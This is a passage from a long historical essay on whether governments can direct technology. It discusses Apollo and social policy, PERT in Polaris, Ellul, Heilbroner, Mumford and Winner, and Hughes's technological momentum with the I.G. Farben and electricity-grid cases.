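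### Small steps or a single plan

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, doubted that governments could make public policy the way systems analysts proposed. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) he compared two ways of making a decision. In the first, officials rank their values, list every possible policy, work out the consequences of each and pick the best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for complicated problems, because nobody has enough time or information, and because people disagree about values and often discover what they want only when they face a concrete choice.

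In practice, he argued, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. They make a small change, see what happens and adjust. This needs less theory, because the last change gives some idea of what the next one will do. Mistakes also stay small enough to correct. And people can support the same measure for different reasons, as a trade union and an employer might with a pension scheme.

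American poverty policy offers some support for Lindblom. At Shriver's target date, about 12 per cent of Americans were still officially poor, and the Nixon administration had already dropped the budgeting system that Johnson imposed on the agencies. Among Americans over 65, however, official poverty fell from 35 per cent in 1959 to about 15 per cent in 1975, largely because Congress raised Social Security pensions several times. The pension system was thirty years old and its administrators already knew how to pay people. Raising pensions didn't require new technology or even an agreed theory of what causes poverty.

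But small steps cannot reach every goal. Paul Schulman, another political scientist, used the space programme in 1975 to argue that some policies are indivisible and achieve little below a certain size. A rocket that gets only halfway to the Moon does not achieve half the goal, and a government that tried one-tenth of Apollo would have learned mainly that the programme was too small. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge were indivisible in much the same way. Schulman's argument is a good defence of large programmes when the goal is indivisible, but it does little to justify them for schools or housing, where officials can improve one classroom or street and check the result before continuing.

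### Why a Moon landing does not show how to fix schools

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at RAND, took up a popular complaint about Apollo, that a country able to land a man on the Moon should be able to solve the problems of the ghetto. Nelson thought political indifference was at best a partial explanation for the failure, because the two tasks differ in kind. Engineers knew a great deal about how to build rockets, and the landing threatened few powerful interests. In schooling, nobody could reliably say which methods would make children learn more, and the people who ran, paid for or used the schools wanted different things from them.

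Paine, the head of NASA, had said something similar in May 1969, two months before Abernathy confronted him at the launch. He told a conference of public administrators that "if we can go to the moon" was a non sequitur when applied to cities. NASA could state measurable goals, he said, and its machines were tested against natural laws that engineers understood, while a city is judged by standards that its residents dispute. NASA could also choose its people and insist on technical discipline, whereas a city has to serve everyone who lives there.

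According to Costa, the British science writer Nigel Calder thought politicians had found Apollo easy to approve because it was useless, in the sense that it did not affect anyone's daily life. Solving problems on Earth, he thought, would have meant arguing over how society should work and offending people who benefited from the existing arrangement. Calling Apollo useless is unfair to the engineering, but Calder was probably right that members of Congress would have found it harder to vote for telling their constituents how to live.

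Two experiments of the period directly tested whether the method would work for other goals. In the mid-1960s California hired aerospace companies to study waste disposal, crime, transport and government information. The sociologist Ida Hoos examined the results at length and was scathing. The team on waste proposed a central authority with almost dictatorial powers, ignoring the counties and cities that already had such powers and meant to keep them. In the second experiment, in 1970–71, the Office of Economic Opportunity hired six companies to teach reading and mathematics in eighteen school districts and tied their pay to test results. Some of the companies brought in teaching machines. Overall, the six companies' pupils did no better than pupils in ordinary classes.

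The companies had a measurable goal and a strong incentive to meet it, two things whose value Apollo is supposed to show, but they did not know how to do the job. It would therefore be too hasty to blame the result only on a shortage of will or money. The trial lasted only one school year, and test scores are a narrow measure of education, so the result does not show that nobody could have done better with more time.

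The optimists had an answer to Nelson some years before he published his book. If changing people is hard, then look for a device that makes the change unnecessary. Weinberg's own examples make it possible to check how well this worked:

- **Safer cars.** Weinberg credited Ralph Nader with seeing that a safer car would save lives faster than teaching people to drive carefully. American road deaths per mile fell by nearly four-fifths in the following fifty years. Better cars were a large part of this, but it took a federal law in 1966 to impose safety standards on manufacturers, and campaigns against drunk driving helped too.
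- **The intrauterine device.** A woman had to accept it only once, where the pill needed a decision every day, and early experience in India looked promising to him. Insertions there peaked within a couple of years and then fell, as women suffered bleeding and clinics gave them too little care afterwards.
- **Nuclear desalination.** He expected huge plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and eventually water cheap enough for farming. Southern California abandoned its planned nuclear desalting plant in 1968 when the estimated cost rose. Desalination did spread later, but mostly without reactors, and chiefly to supply cities.

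Weinberg himself called technological fixes "incomplete and metastable" because they tend to replace one social problem with another, and he accepted that implementing them takes social action. His more modest claim, that technology can give reformers more time and more options, holds up well.

In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz argued that a technological fix is promising when the technology itself contains most of the link between cause and effect, when people can agree on whether it worked, and when research can build on an existing, reliable technical core. A vaccine meets these tests, since it protects in much the same way whoever gives the injection, whereas the results of a method of teaching reading depend on the teacher, the class and the school. By these tests, the optimists' approach could work for some goals but not all, and they can hope to extend it to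 others by learning more. Paine wanted cities to experiment, measure the results and allow for failures, and he thought the lack of a useful social theory was no excuse for waiting.

### What PERT did for Polaris

Some critics doubted that the famous management techniques had been responsible even for the technical successes. PERT, the method that Apollo used to chart which tasks held up others, came from Polaris, the US Navy's programme to build a missile that submarines could fire from under water. The Navy introduced it in 1958. For each task on the chart, planners asked for an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*, and calculated an expected time:

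*t* = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

The chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest determines when the whole project finishes, so managers know which delays matter most. A task outside that chain can run a little late without delaying anything else.

Polaris went to sea in November 1960, years ahead of its first schedule. Many people credited PERT, but the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky reported in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that the engineers running the technical branches made little use of it and that contractors resisted it. Much of the missile's development was complete before PERT covered the programme properly. PERT was valuable mainly for its effect on outsiders. Visitors from Congress, the Pentagon and the rest of the Navy saw the charts and computers, concluded that the managers had the programme under control, and left them alone.

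Sapolsky attributed the programme's success to able people, competition among contractors, technical freedom and great skill in bureaucratic politics, none of which an agency could get from a manual. His finding casts doubt on the idea that cities could import the programme's techniques, because an agency that copied PERT would be copying the part that had impressed visitors.

An optimist can accept nearly all of this. Polaris worked, and protecting its engineers from interference helped them, even if the charts did so by looking impressive. Not every technique was mainly for show, either. Apollo's change board regularly turned down engineers' proposals, which is hard to see as public relations. But keeping outsiders away is harder to justify for other goals. A missile office can reasonably ask them to stay away until the missile flies. In a programme for schools or housing, the outsiders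 include the parents and tenants it is supposed to help, and hiding the work from them would remove the feedback that Webb and Paine thought essential.

### Public support and the "bubble"

Polls show that many Americans did not support Apollo, particularly when asked about its cost, although it is often remembered as something nearly all of them wanted. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, collected the surveys in 2003 and found that a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only in July 1969, as the astronauts landed. Support for the landing itself was higher. *Exuberant Innovations* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008) reports that in 1964 between 64 and 69 per cent favoured putting an American on the Moon. By summer 1965 a third of the public wanted to cut the space budget, while 16 per cent wanted to raise it. Over the next three and a half years the share wanting cuts rose to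 40 per cent. In 1973 only foreign aid had less support than space exploration.

The left in Western Europe had generally favoured both science and state planning, but the Moon landing divided it. Costa identifies three enthusiasts who wanted to use the method for socialism. Tony Benn, Britain's Minister of Technology, admired how the project coordinated hundreds of thousands of workers on a tight timetable, and wrote that "mankind may need that instrument for other pressing problems". The German computer scientist Karl Steinbuch thought Apollo showed how to carry out a big task. The Italian communist Emilio Sereni, who had championed Lysenko's biology in the 1940s, thought the possibilities for human power were practically unlimited.

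Their opponents were Jungk, Calder and Marcello Cini, a physicist in the Italian Communist Party. Cini called Apollo "an ignoble deception" that persuaded ordinary people to expect technology to solve their problems while capitalism stayed in place. Jungk thought the programme was tied to the military and that its sponsors had escaped democratic scrutiny. Most politicians on the left were in between. They praised the astronauts and then asked about cancer, or about the famine in Biafra, which was trying to break away from Nigeria.

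Many of these moderate critics accepted the optimists' inference. The German Social Democrats said that humanity had the means and the knowledge to solve its social problems, and that the flight to the Moon had proved it. They objected to the goals governments had chosen, but did not doubt that governments could achieve others. Others in the same parties were more careful. Karl Schiller, the West German economics minister, wanted the state to promote new technology for housing, transport and the environment directly, rather than through space or weapons programmes. By 1970 Anthony Crosland of the British Labour Party was warning against pursuing every innovation regardless of its cost, citing Concorde as an example.

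Gisler and Sornette explain Apollo's progress differently, as a "societal bubble" in which collective enthusiasm leads people to spend more and take larger risks than ordinary calculation would justify. Apollo's budget fits this explanation fairly well at first sight. It rose from $160 million in the 1962 financial year to nearly $3 billion in 1966, then fell to $601 million in 1972. Congress approved the first big increase in July 1961 with hardly a dissenting vote, and economists who questioned the supposed benefits had little effect. Public interest faded quickly after the first landing, and no one has since repeated spending on that scale. Apollo's leaders also knew they were being bold, and Webb wrote in *A Perspective on Apollo* that the project's "temerity" sometimes overwhelmed him.

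Gisler and Sornette also rely on individuals' willingness to risk their lives. Grissom said before a flight in 1965 that the conquest of space was "worth the risk of life", and the Air Force doctor John Stapp strapped himself to rocket sleds to measure how much deceleration a body could stand. But Stapp began that research in 1947, and other astronauts they quote flew on the Space Shuttle long after Apollo. People like this seem to have accepted high risks before, during and after the supposed bubble, so their courage is poor evidence of a change in the national mood.

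The polling evidence is weaker still. Gisler and Sornette describe opinion in 1965 as 66 per cent positive, but they seem to have counted everyone who did not ask for cuts as positive. About half the public wanted neither a cut nor an increase, or had no view, which looks more like acquiescence than over-enthusiasm. The budget would also have peaked some years before the landing whatever the public felt, because a programme to develop a rocket spends most before it flies, while it is building factories, test stands and the first vehicles. If there was a bubble, it was mainly among politicians, contractors and engineers, and even they had doubts. Kennedy twice proposed going to the Moon jointly with the Soviet Union, and Johnson later insisted that Congress had never promised the money.

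If the method depends on a bubble, it would be hard to use elsewhere, because a government cannot create one when it needs it. Gisler and Sornette are more optimistic. They think that such episodes, though wasteful, let societies explore possibilities that cautious investors would avoid, and that the benefits may take decades to appear. An optimist could add that Apollo reached its goal after much of the enthusiasm had gone. NASA had already bought most of the equipment by the time public support fell and the budget began to shrink. That works for a project with an end point, but a school system needs funding every year.

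## Technology as a force that escapes direction

Most critics of the Apollo method accepted that NASA had controlled Apollo, and doubted only that the same approach would work on schools or poverty. Four writers of the period had a more basic doubt, which applied to Apollo as well. They thought engineers and officials could reach a chosen technical goal and still have little say over where technology as a whole was going.

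### The one best means

The most sweeping version came from Jacques Ellul, a professor at Bordeaux. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954) uses the word "technique" for any standardised method of getting a result, including economic plans and propaganda campaigns as well as machinery. People have always had techniques in this sense, even if only a way of climbing a tree to pick fruit. But Ellul argued that modern people deliberately examine and compare their methods and keep the most efficient. He called this the search for "the one best means in every field", and he found it in everything from shaving to the Normandy landings.

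Ellul argued that once people have measured which of two methods is more efficient, they no longer choose between them. He called this automatism. In his view, a person who seems to choose the more efficient method is only recording a result, as they would be in saying that four is larger than three.

The comparison with numbers works only if there is a single scale. Methods differ in cost, speed and safety, and no calculation can determine how much of one is worth how much of another. In one of Ellul's own examples, industrialists who had concentrated their factories as far as they could later tried to spread them out again. He explained that the first method had proved less efficient "from another point of view", but somebody had to adopt that point of view and could not have arrived at it by arithmetic. Automatism better describes what happens after people have agreed on a measure. Once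 Kennedy had chosen a deadline for reaching the Moon, for example, von Braun gave up his own route because another was more likely to meet it.

Ellul also argued that people who keep to tradition or personal judgement will lose to rivals who use a more efficient method. He thought only propaganda could answer propaganda, and he quoted Hitler's remark that an enemy must learn to fight poison gas with poison gas. This argument from competition is more persuasive than the point about numbers, and Allan Dafoe later based a narrower thesis on military and economic rivalry. But gas was a poor example, because Britain and Germany both held large stocks of it in the Second World War and neither used it against the other's troops.

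### Growth without a plan

Ellul thought that technique also grows without anyone directing it, and he stated two laws of this growth. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. The second is that it tends to be geometric, because people can combine one technique with another. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible, and mathematical methods that the military devised for its own decisions soon spread to other organisations.

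The arithmetic gives him some support. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. If any number of them can be combined, ten make 1,013 combinations and twenty make more than a million, and each new technique roughly doubles the total. But most of these possible combinations are useless, and somebody has to pay to find the useful ones.

On this view, the individual inventor hardly matters. Thousands of people make small improvements, and when conditions are right, almost anyone with the necessary training can take the next step. Ellul's main example was atomic research. By 1939, he wrote, Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached nearly the same point, and the Americans pulled ahead because of the war and because the other countries lacked the means.

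Technology also grows because people repair the damage it does with further techniques. Householders fitted their sinks with disposal units, which washed food waste into the rivers. Bacteria need a lot of oxygen to break this waste down, so engineers had to find a way to put oxygen into rivers. Soil erosion was harder to repair. Farmers in Brazil had cleared forest to grow sugar cane, and the soil washed away. One expert whom Ellul cited on soil conservation in the Americas wanted officials to decide which crops farmers could grow and to move people off endangered land, so the repair required a new technique of government as well as one of farming.

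In the book's last chapter, Ellul dismissed the more ambitious remedies for the same reason. Some technicians hoped that "thinking machines" would help people cope with their technical surroundings, but he called such machines merely "techniques of the second degree". Others wanted to study human needs scientifically to give technology proper goals. He replied that such a study would cover only needs that could be measured, and would lead to redefining human beings to suit the methods.

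This holds up well as an observation about repairs, and even Weinberg conceded it about his technological fixes. But Ellul went further and wrote that every technical application has some unforeseeable effects that are much worse than doing without it would have been, which is very hard to believe of spectacles, for example.

Ellul also rejected the idea that technology is neutral and only its uses are good or bad. He argued that a technique is already a way of using something. On this view, a driver who runs over a neighbour has committed a crime rather than found another use for the car. Ellul concluded that people can follow the technical rules or leave the technique alone, but they cannot redirect it to suit their morals. He thought police files showed where this leads, because the police need to know about everyone to be sure of catching criminals. In 1951 the prefect of police in Paris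 described files on anybody the police had ever suspected, and Ellul guessed that these would cover half of all adult men.

### Whether anything could refute him

Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In his foreword to the 1964 English edition, he said that he was describing a probable course of events and might be wrong. He said his forecast could fail if a general war destroyed technological society, if enough people saw the danger and asserted their freedom, or if God intervened. He compared himself to a doctor who gives a prognosis knowing that the patient could die of something else.

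The rest of the book is much less open, and in the last chapter Ellul calls it "vanity" to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world. The two statements are consistent only if he means that people will not control technology while they go on as they are, rather than that they cannot. That would make his thesis the norm-based version in Bimber's classification, in which people could control the pace of technology but have stopped trying.

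However, it is hard to see how anyone would recognise the second of Ellul's three events, because his account treats every successful act of control as more technique. He says that when a state intervenes in technology for sentimental or theoretical reasons, the effect is nil or harmful, and that when it intervenes by political technique, two techniques have combined. He also says that people abandon a harmful method only as a result of some new technical advance.

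In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. After protests the government held back, and a law of 1978 created a commission to supervise such files. The public seems to have refused the kind of technique that Ellul had warned about. Ellul could reasonably answer that the commission was itself an administrative technique. But if his thesis would be confirmed whether or not the government linked the files, it can't be used to predict which would happen.

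Some of Ellul's narrower claims are easier to test, and they hold up less well. He wrote that atomic research had to pass through the bomb before it could produce useful power, because a bomb was the simplest application. But Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and Canada had a reactor working in September 1945 and never built a bomb of its own. In the same passage, Ellul admitted that atomic research of every kind would have halted without the state's military aims. This concedes a lot, because it makes the pace of the whole technology depend on what governments wanted.

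### A fixed order of inventions

The American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) made a more modest case in *Do Machines Make History?*, with evidence that others could check. He started from Karl Marx's line that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He asked separately whether technologies appear in a fixed order and whether a given technology brings a particular kind of society with it.

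Heilbroner thought that technologies develop in a roughly fixed order. Societies had to master the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. He offered three pieces of evidence. First, different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Second, most advances are small, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, he believed that many scientists could say in general terms what technology would be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years. He did not regard this as proof, and warned that it is easy to mistake what came first for the cause of what came next.

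Heilbroner's explanation for the order in which technologies appear is stronger than the evidence for it. People need both an understanding of a technology and the skill to make its parts before they can build it. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large, accurately sized iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder in the eighteenth century. A steam engine also needs other industries that can adapt their products to it, and those industries require capital that a society accumulates slowly. Heilbroner describes Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating machine as "born too soon".

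These limits restrict what a society can build at a given time. No president in 1900 could have bought an atomic bomb at any price. But even if technologies must be developed in a certain order, a society can stop at one step and need not take the next as soon as it becomes possible. Heilbroner allowed for this by limiting his claim to societies that want to develop their productive technology, and he observed that many have not wanted to.

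Heilbroner was more cautious on the second question, whether technology determines how a society is organized. Medieval craftsmen could work at home and mostly at their own hours, while a steam-powered factory needed workers on site whenever the machinery was running, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had the same kind of factory without the capitalists. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". A society with computers might have either capitalists or commissars, but it would certainly have technicians and bureaucrats. He called this view "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

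Predictability is the weakest part of the case. Ellul summarises forecasts for 2000 by American and Russian scientists, which the magazine *L'Express* published in 1960. Forty years is well within Heilbroner's range. The scientists were right about inhabited satellites, but wrong to expect routine voyages to the Moon, wholly synthetic food, an end to disease, and machines that would send knowledge straight into the nervous system. They also expected world population to have quadrupled and stabilised by 2000, but it had roughly doubled and was still growing.

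Ellul and Heilbroner disagreed about whether technology is predictable. Ellul thought nobody could know where the next invention would appear, because technique grows by itself. Heilbroner took predictability as a sign that technology develops in a fixed sequence. If both predictability and unpredictability can count as evidence that technology follows its own path, neither is very good evidence.

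### What simultaneous discovery shows

Both writers relied on simultaneous discovery. If several people are close to the same result, the result does not depend on any one of them, and a scientist who refuses to go on will usually delay it only a little. This limits how much an individual can change the pace of discovery, but that is a much weaker claim than inevitability.

The discoverers are often not independent. German chemists published their evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939, and physicists in several countries confirmed it within weeks. If researchers in different countries had reached the same point that year, it was partly because they read the same journals. What happened next also varied among the five countries that Ellul listed. The United States had a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and France in 1960, while Germany and Norway have never built one. The shared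 knowledge made a bomb possible in all five, but whether and when each got one depended on money, war and government decisions.

Heilbroner supports his argument with a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who found 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Gilfillan asked why inventions would arrive in such groups if they had no cause. They probably did so because many people wanted to fly, or to have fewer children. But the count also suggests that the outcome was open, because wanting to fly does not determine which of the 21 methods people will adopt. Later scholars of social shaping emphasized this kind of choice.

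Heilbroner himself provides the best counterexample. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but it did not become established in either country because there was too little government or market interest. It succeeded in the United States, which had expensive labour, no guild traditions and a government willing to support it. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence of what people will find when many of them are looking, but it doesn't reliably predict what a society will do with the discovery.

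Heilbroner would probably have accepted much of this, because he restricted technological determinism to the historical period of "high capitalism and low socialism". Markets had begun to reward inventors systematically and to spread their inventions through the economy, while the belief in laissez-faire kept governments from cushioning the effects. Technical change therefore felt like an impersonal force to the people living through it. He thought this would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

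In his account, weak institutions cause the lack of control, and stronger ones could end it. His thesis applies least to the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, which did not depend on a market.

### The magnificent bribe

Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, was more interested in who controls technology. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he claimed that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. The democratic kind is small in scale and stays under the direction of the farmer or craftsman, even when it includes machines. The authoritarian kind began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into labour armies that worked like a single machine. These early systems were limited because workers sometimes disobeyed and most people lived in farming villages that resisted being absorbed into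 them. Automation has since removed the problem of disobedience, because machines have no purposes of their own.

Mumford called the inventors of nuclear bombs, rockets and computers "the pyramid builders of our own age". He could have accepted everything that admirers claimed for Groves and NASA, since building a pyramid also took successful control. But he thought that no ruler directs the modern system as a pharaoh did, and that its managers and scientists are trapped in it too and equate its growth with their own good.

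Mumford argued that democratic nations accept this system because it offers them "a magnificent bribe". It provides everyone with food, housing, medical care, transport and entertainment in quantities that even the rich seldom had before. In return, people must ask for nothing the system does not provide and take everything it does, in the amounts it requires. Once they accept, he wrote, "no further choice remains".

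Mumford's account of why people go along with large technical systems is shrewd, and it doesn't depend on a law of technical development. People accept the bargain because the goods are real. But the bargain is less binding than he suggested. People can accept antibiotics without accepting motorways, and Mumford himself was pleased that childbirth was moving away from hospital routine and giving the initiative back to mothers, in a country that had accepted the bargain long before. His history is also somewhat too neat. He praised the pottery of fifth-century Athens as free of the slave-driver's whip, although slaves worked in Athenian potteries.

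Mumford said explicitly that he was giving a warning, not a prediction. He wanted people to cut the system back until they could intervene in it again, even if that meant fewer goods, and to redesign cities around walking. His main contribution to the argument about control is to make readers suspicious of the word "society", because when people say that American society chose to build the bomb, they mean that Roosevelt and a few officials did.

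### A machine for picking tomatoes

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, came to the subject as a student at Berkeley. In December 1964 he heard a speaker urge the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of a machine, by which the speaker meant an institution such as the university. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, examined the fear that technology is out of control as a theme in political thought. Three of the book's ideas matter most here:

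- Technological drift happens when many people make decisions for their own reasons and the effects add up to something that none of them intended.
- A technological imperative is a condition that people have to meet before a technology will work, so that anyone who wants the technology must also change its surroundings.
- Reverse adaptation happens when people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have.

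A case from Winner's 1980 essay illustrates all three, though he used it to argue that a machine can have a built-in bias towards some social groups. Researchers at the University of California began developing a mechanical tomato harvester in the late 1940s. Farmworkers used to go through a field three or four times, picking only the ripe tomatoes. The harvester goes down each row once, cuts the plants off at the ground and shakes the fruit loose.

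This method works only if the fruit survives the shaking and the grower has enough land to justify a machine that cost more than $50,000. These conditions are technological imperatives. Breeders met the first by producing tomatoes that were hardier and, as Winner notes, less tasty. This was reverse adaptation, because people presumably wanted a machine that would pick good tomatoes cheaply, but when the machine damaged the fruit, the researchers changed the tomato to suit the machine.

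Drift accounts for much of what happened to California's tomato growers. There were about 4,000 of them in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though those 600 produced substantially more tomatoes. The mechanical harvester saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton, while an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. According to Winner, two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry in fewer hands.

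The harvester's spread was partly the result of public decisions, however. Congress let the programme that brought Mexican labourers to American farms lapse at the end of 1964, and by the end of the decade machines were picking nearly all of California's canning tomatoes. The research was also partly a public decision, because taxpayers had helped pay for it. An organisation representing farmworkers sued the university, arguing that it was spending public money to benefit a few private interests.

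### Impossible or only neglected

The four writers deny different kinds of control.

| | Building | Pace | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul | People can do it, but no individual matters much | None while people put efficiency first | None, because a technique already includes its use |
| Heilbroner | Only within the knowledge and skill of the time | The order is roughly fixed, but incentives affect the direction | Technology largely determines how people organise work, but not their politics |
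| Mumford | Very great, for those who run the system | Recoverable if people accept fewer goods | Lost to the system, unless people cut it back |
| Winner | Not in dispute | Open, through decisions on whether to adopt a technology | Partly settled by the design, before anyone uses it |

None of the four denies that a government can build what the knowledge of its time allows, so the atomic bomb and the Moon landing are not evidence against them.

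Of the four, Winner is the easiest to misread, because his title suggests that nobody is in charge. Winner wrote that people had accepted the disruptions of technology as inevitable "simply because no one bothered to ask whether there were other possibilities". In the later essay, he locates those possibilities in two kinds of decision, whether to have a technology at all, as with the supersonic airliner, and how to design it once people have agreed to have it. Electronic sorters, which engineers later added to the tomato harvester, again changed its effects on wealth and power in Californian farming. Particular people make these choices at particular times, so Winner seems to regard control as neglected rather than impossible.

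But neglect can become hard to undo. In 1960 the university could have put its money into a smaller machine with little loss to anyone. By 1973 some 3,400 growers had left the business, and those who remained had arranged their farms around the large one. Thomas Hughes called this kind of hardening technological momentum. The word "neglect" also doesn't quite fit the farmworkers, who hadn't overlooked the alternatives but had no say in what the university's engineers designed. By the time their lawyers went to court, most of the jobs had gone.

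## How large systems and rivalry limit choice

A Californian tomato grower who wanted to go back to hand picking in 1973 would already have paid for a harvester and laid out the fields to suit it, and neighbours who kept their machines would have sold more cheaply. These obstacles come from past investment and from what rivals will do if someone holds back, and neither depends on an inner logic of technology like the one Ellul described. They are also easier to test than Ellul's theory, because there are records of investment and rivalry.

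### A chemical firm looks for new uses

The American historian Thomas Hughes introduced the term "technological momentum" in 1969, in an article on the German chemical industry between 1898 and 1933. He followed one technique, hydrogenation, in which chemists combine hydrogen with another substance, often at very high pressure. In 1913 the chemical company BASF opened the first plant to make ammonia this way, for use in fertiliser. Ammonia is also a raw material for explosives, and during the First World War the German government wanted as much as BASF could make. The firm built a second, far larger works at Leuna, which opened in 1917.

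When the war ended, BASF still had the works, the compressors and a large staff who could run reactions at pressures few other firms could handle, so its managers looked for other things to make. BASF began making methanol in 1923, according to its *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*, and in 1927 the first tank car of petrol made from coal left Leuna. Friedrich Bergius, a chemist in Hanover, had patented the process in 1913, and BASF's Matthias Pier adapted it for large-scale production. The process suited Germany, which had plenty of coal but was turning to liquid fuels, as Stranges (1984) explains in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*.

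In 1925 BASF merged with five other companies to form I.G. Farben. Many geologists then expected oil to become scarce, but drillers found huge new fields, the Depression cut demand, and petrol cost much more to make from coal than to import. HKW's *The Magnifying Glass* recounts that the coal-to-petrol project nearly failed because of its costs. The managers could have closed the plant, but they would have had to write off much of what they had spent. Instead they looked for someone who would guarantee them a market.

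At first, the Nazi Party's press attacked the fuel programme and its agitators denounced the firm's head, Carl Bosch, as a liberal. According to the record of the later Nuremberg trial, which Mazal Library reproduces, two of the firm's men, Heinrich Bütefisch and Heinrich Gattineau, went to see Hitler in 1932, and he assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support the programme. On 14 December 1933, with Hitler in power, the firm signed an agreement with the economics ministry that guaranteed it a price and a volume of sales. Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the hydrogenation works with keeping Germany fighting in the Second World War.

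In Hughes's explanation, I.G. Farben had a process, a plant and specialists, and it needed a customer, whether or not anyone at the firm was a Nazi in 1932. This explains well why the managers persisted, but less well which customer they would end up with. In 1929 the firm had sold most of its foreign rights in the process to Standard Oil of New Jersey, which used hydrogenation to get more petrol out of oil residues. The same skills could therefore serve an American refinery or a German dictatorship, depending on who would pay.

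Momentum also does not excuse what followed. Sunk costs can explain why managers wanted a state contract in 1933, but not everything that some of them later did to keep it. The Nuremberg judges convicted Bütefisch over forced labour at the plant the firm built beside Auschwitz, and acquitted Gattineau.

### Young systems and mature ones

Hughes gave a more general account in *Networks of Power* (1983), which compares how Chicago, Berlin and London got their electricity between 1880 and 1930. He studied systems, meaning the generators and wires together with the companies, laws, engineers and customers that keep them running. In *American Genesis* he complained that people usually associate modern technology with objects such as the car or the electric light and overlook the systems behind them.

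Engineers in the three cities had access to much the same equipment but built very different systems. In Chicago, Samuel Insull bought up small companies and merged them. Electricity is hard to store, so a company needs enough generators for its busiest hour, and if it sells only lighting, most of them stand idle all day. Insull offered low rates to tramways and factories, which used power in the daytime. His generators then earned money for more hours, so he could cut prices, which brought in more customers.

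London's electricity supply, by contrast, was fragmented. An act of 1882 discouraged investors by letting local authorities buy out an electricity company after 21 years, and the boroughs guarded their independence. By the First World War, Greater London had 65 electricity undertakings, supplying current at ten different frequencies. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) reports Hughes's view that this held back London's industry while Chicago's output grew rapidly. The comparison is strong evidence that politics shaped the systems while they were young, although electricity is unlikely to explain the whole gap because the cities differed in so many other ways.

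As a system grows, its engineers concentrate on the part that is holding it back. Hughes called this a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of the front that has fallen behind the rest. Early power stations used direct current, which they could not send far without wasting much of the power. Inventors in several countries were building the same kind of system, so they worked on that problem at the same time, and many arrived at alternating current with transformers.

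A mature system is harder to redirect because so many people depend on it. Manufacturers have designed products for it, banks have lent to it, and universities train people to run it. In a 1987 essay Hughes wrote that such systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". Japan's electricity grid is an example. In the 1890s a Tokyo company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and an Osaka company bought American ones that ran at 60. Each half of the country then built its network and appliances to match. When the 2011 tsunami knocked out power stations in the east, the converters between the halves could carry only about a gigawatt, although the west had electricity to spare. Engineers starting today would choose a single frequency, but switching to one now would mean changing equipment across half the country.

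### Eisenhower's two warnings

President Dwight Eisenhower described a similar pattern in the American state in his farewell address of 17 January 1961. He said the country had no permanent arms industry until the Second World War, and makers of ordinary goods switched to weapons when they had to. By 1961, he said, three and a half million people worked directly in defence, and the country spent more on it each year than the net income of all its corporations. He warned of "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex".

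The words "or unsought" bring Eisenhower close to Hughes, because they cover influence that grows without a conspiracy. If a bomber factory employs ten thousand voters, their senator will find reasons why the country needs the bomber, and may sincerely believe them.

Eisenhower's second warning was about research, and it covered two dangers. The first was that a government contract was becoming almost a substitute for curiosity among scholars, so that funding would determine what they worked on. The second was that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite", with scientists setting the government's goals. Vannevar Bush had hoped in 1945 to avoid the first danger by letting scientists choose their own topics, but by 1960 about four-fifths of federal research money was for defence.

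Many scientists took offence at the speech. Kistiakowsky, who had made the explosive charges for the plutonium bomb and was now Eisenhower's science adviser, explained that the President meant military research, not science in general. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed research at the Pentagon, later asked Eisenhower whom he had in mind. York recalled that Eisenhower named Wernher von Braun and Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb.

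The B-70 bomber is a fair test of how strong the military-industrial complex was. Eisenhower cut the programme to a single prototype in 1959 because he thought missiles would make the bomber obsolete. The Air Force and its supporters in Congress got much of the money restored in the election year of 1960. Kennedy cut it again in 1961, and the next year a House committee tried to order his administration to spend more on it than he wanted. He refused, and only two of the aircraft ever flew. The lobby kept the programme funded for years but could not get the bomber into production against the opposition of two successive presidents. Total defence spending also fell, from about 9 per cent of GDP in 1961 to under 5 per cent by the late 1970s. Eisenhower was right about the complex's influence, but the record does not support the stronger belief that elected governments had lost control of the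 arms budget.

### What can break momentum

Hughes himself thought technology was quite tamable. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview, his evidence includes the small-town councils that held up electrification in Victorian England for years. But those councils were resisting a young system, which on his own theory is easier to control than an established one, so established systems provide better evidence.

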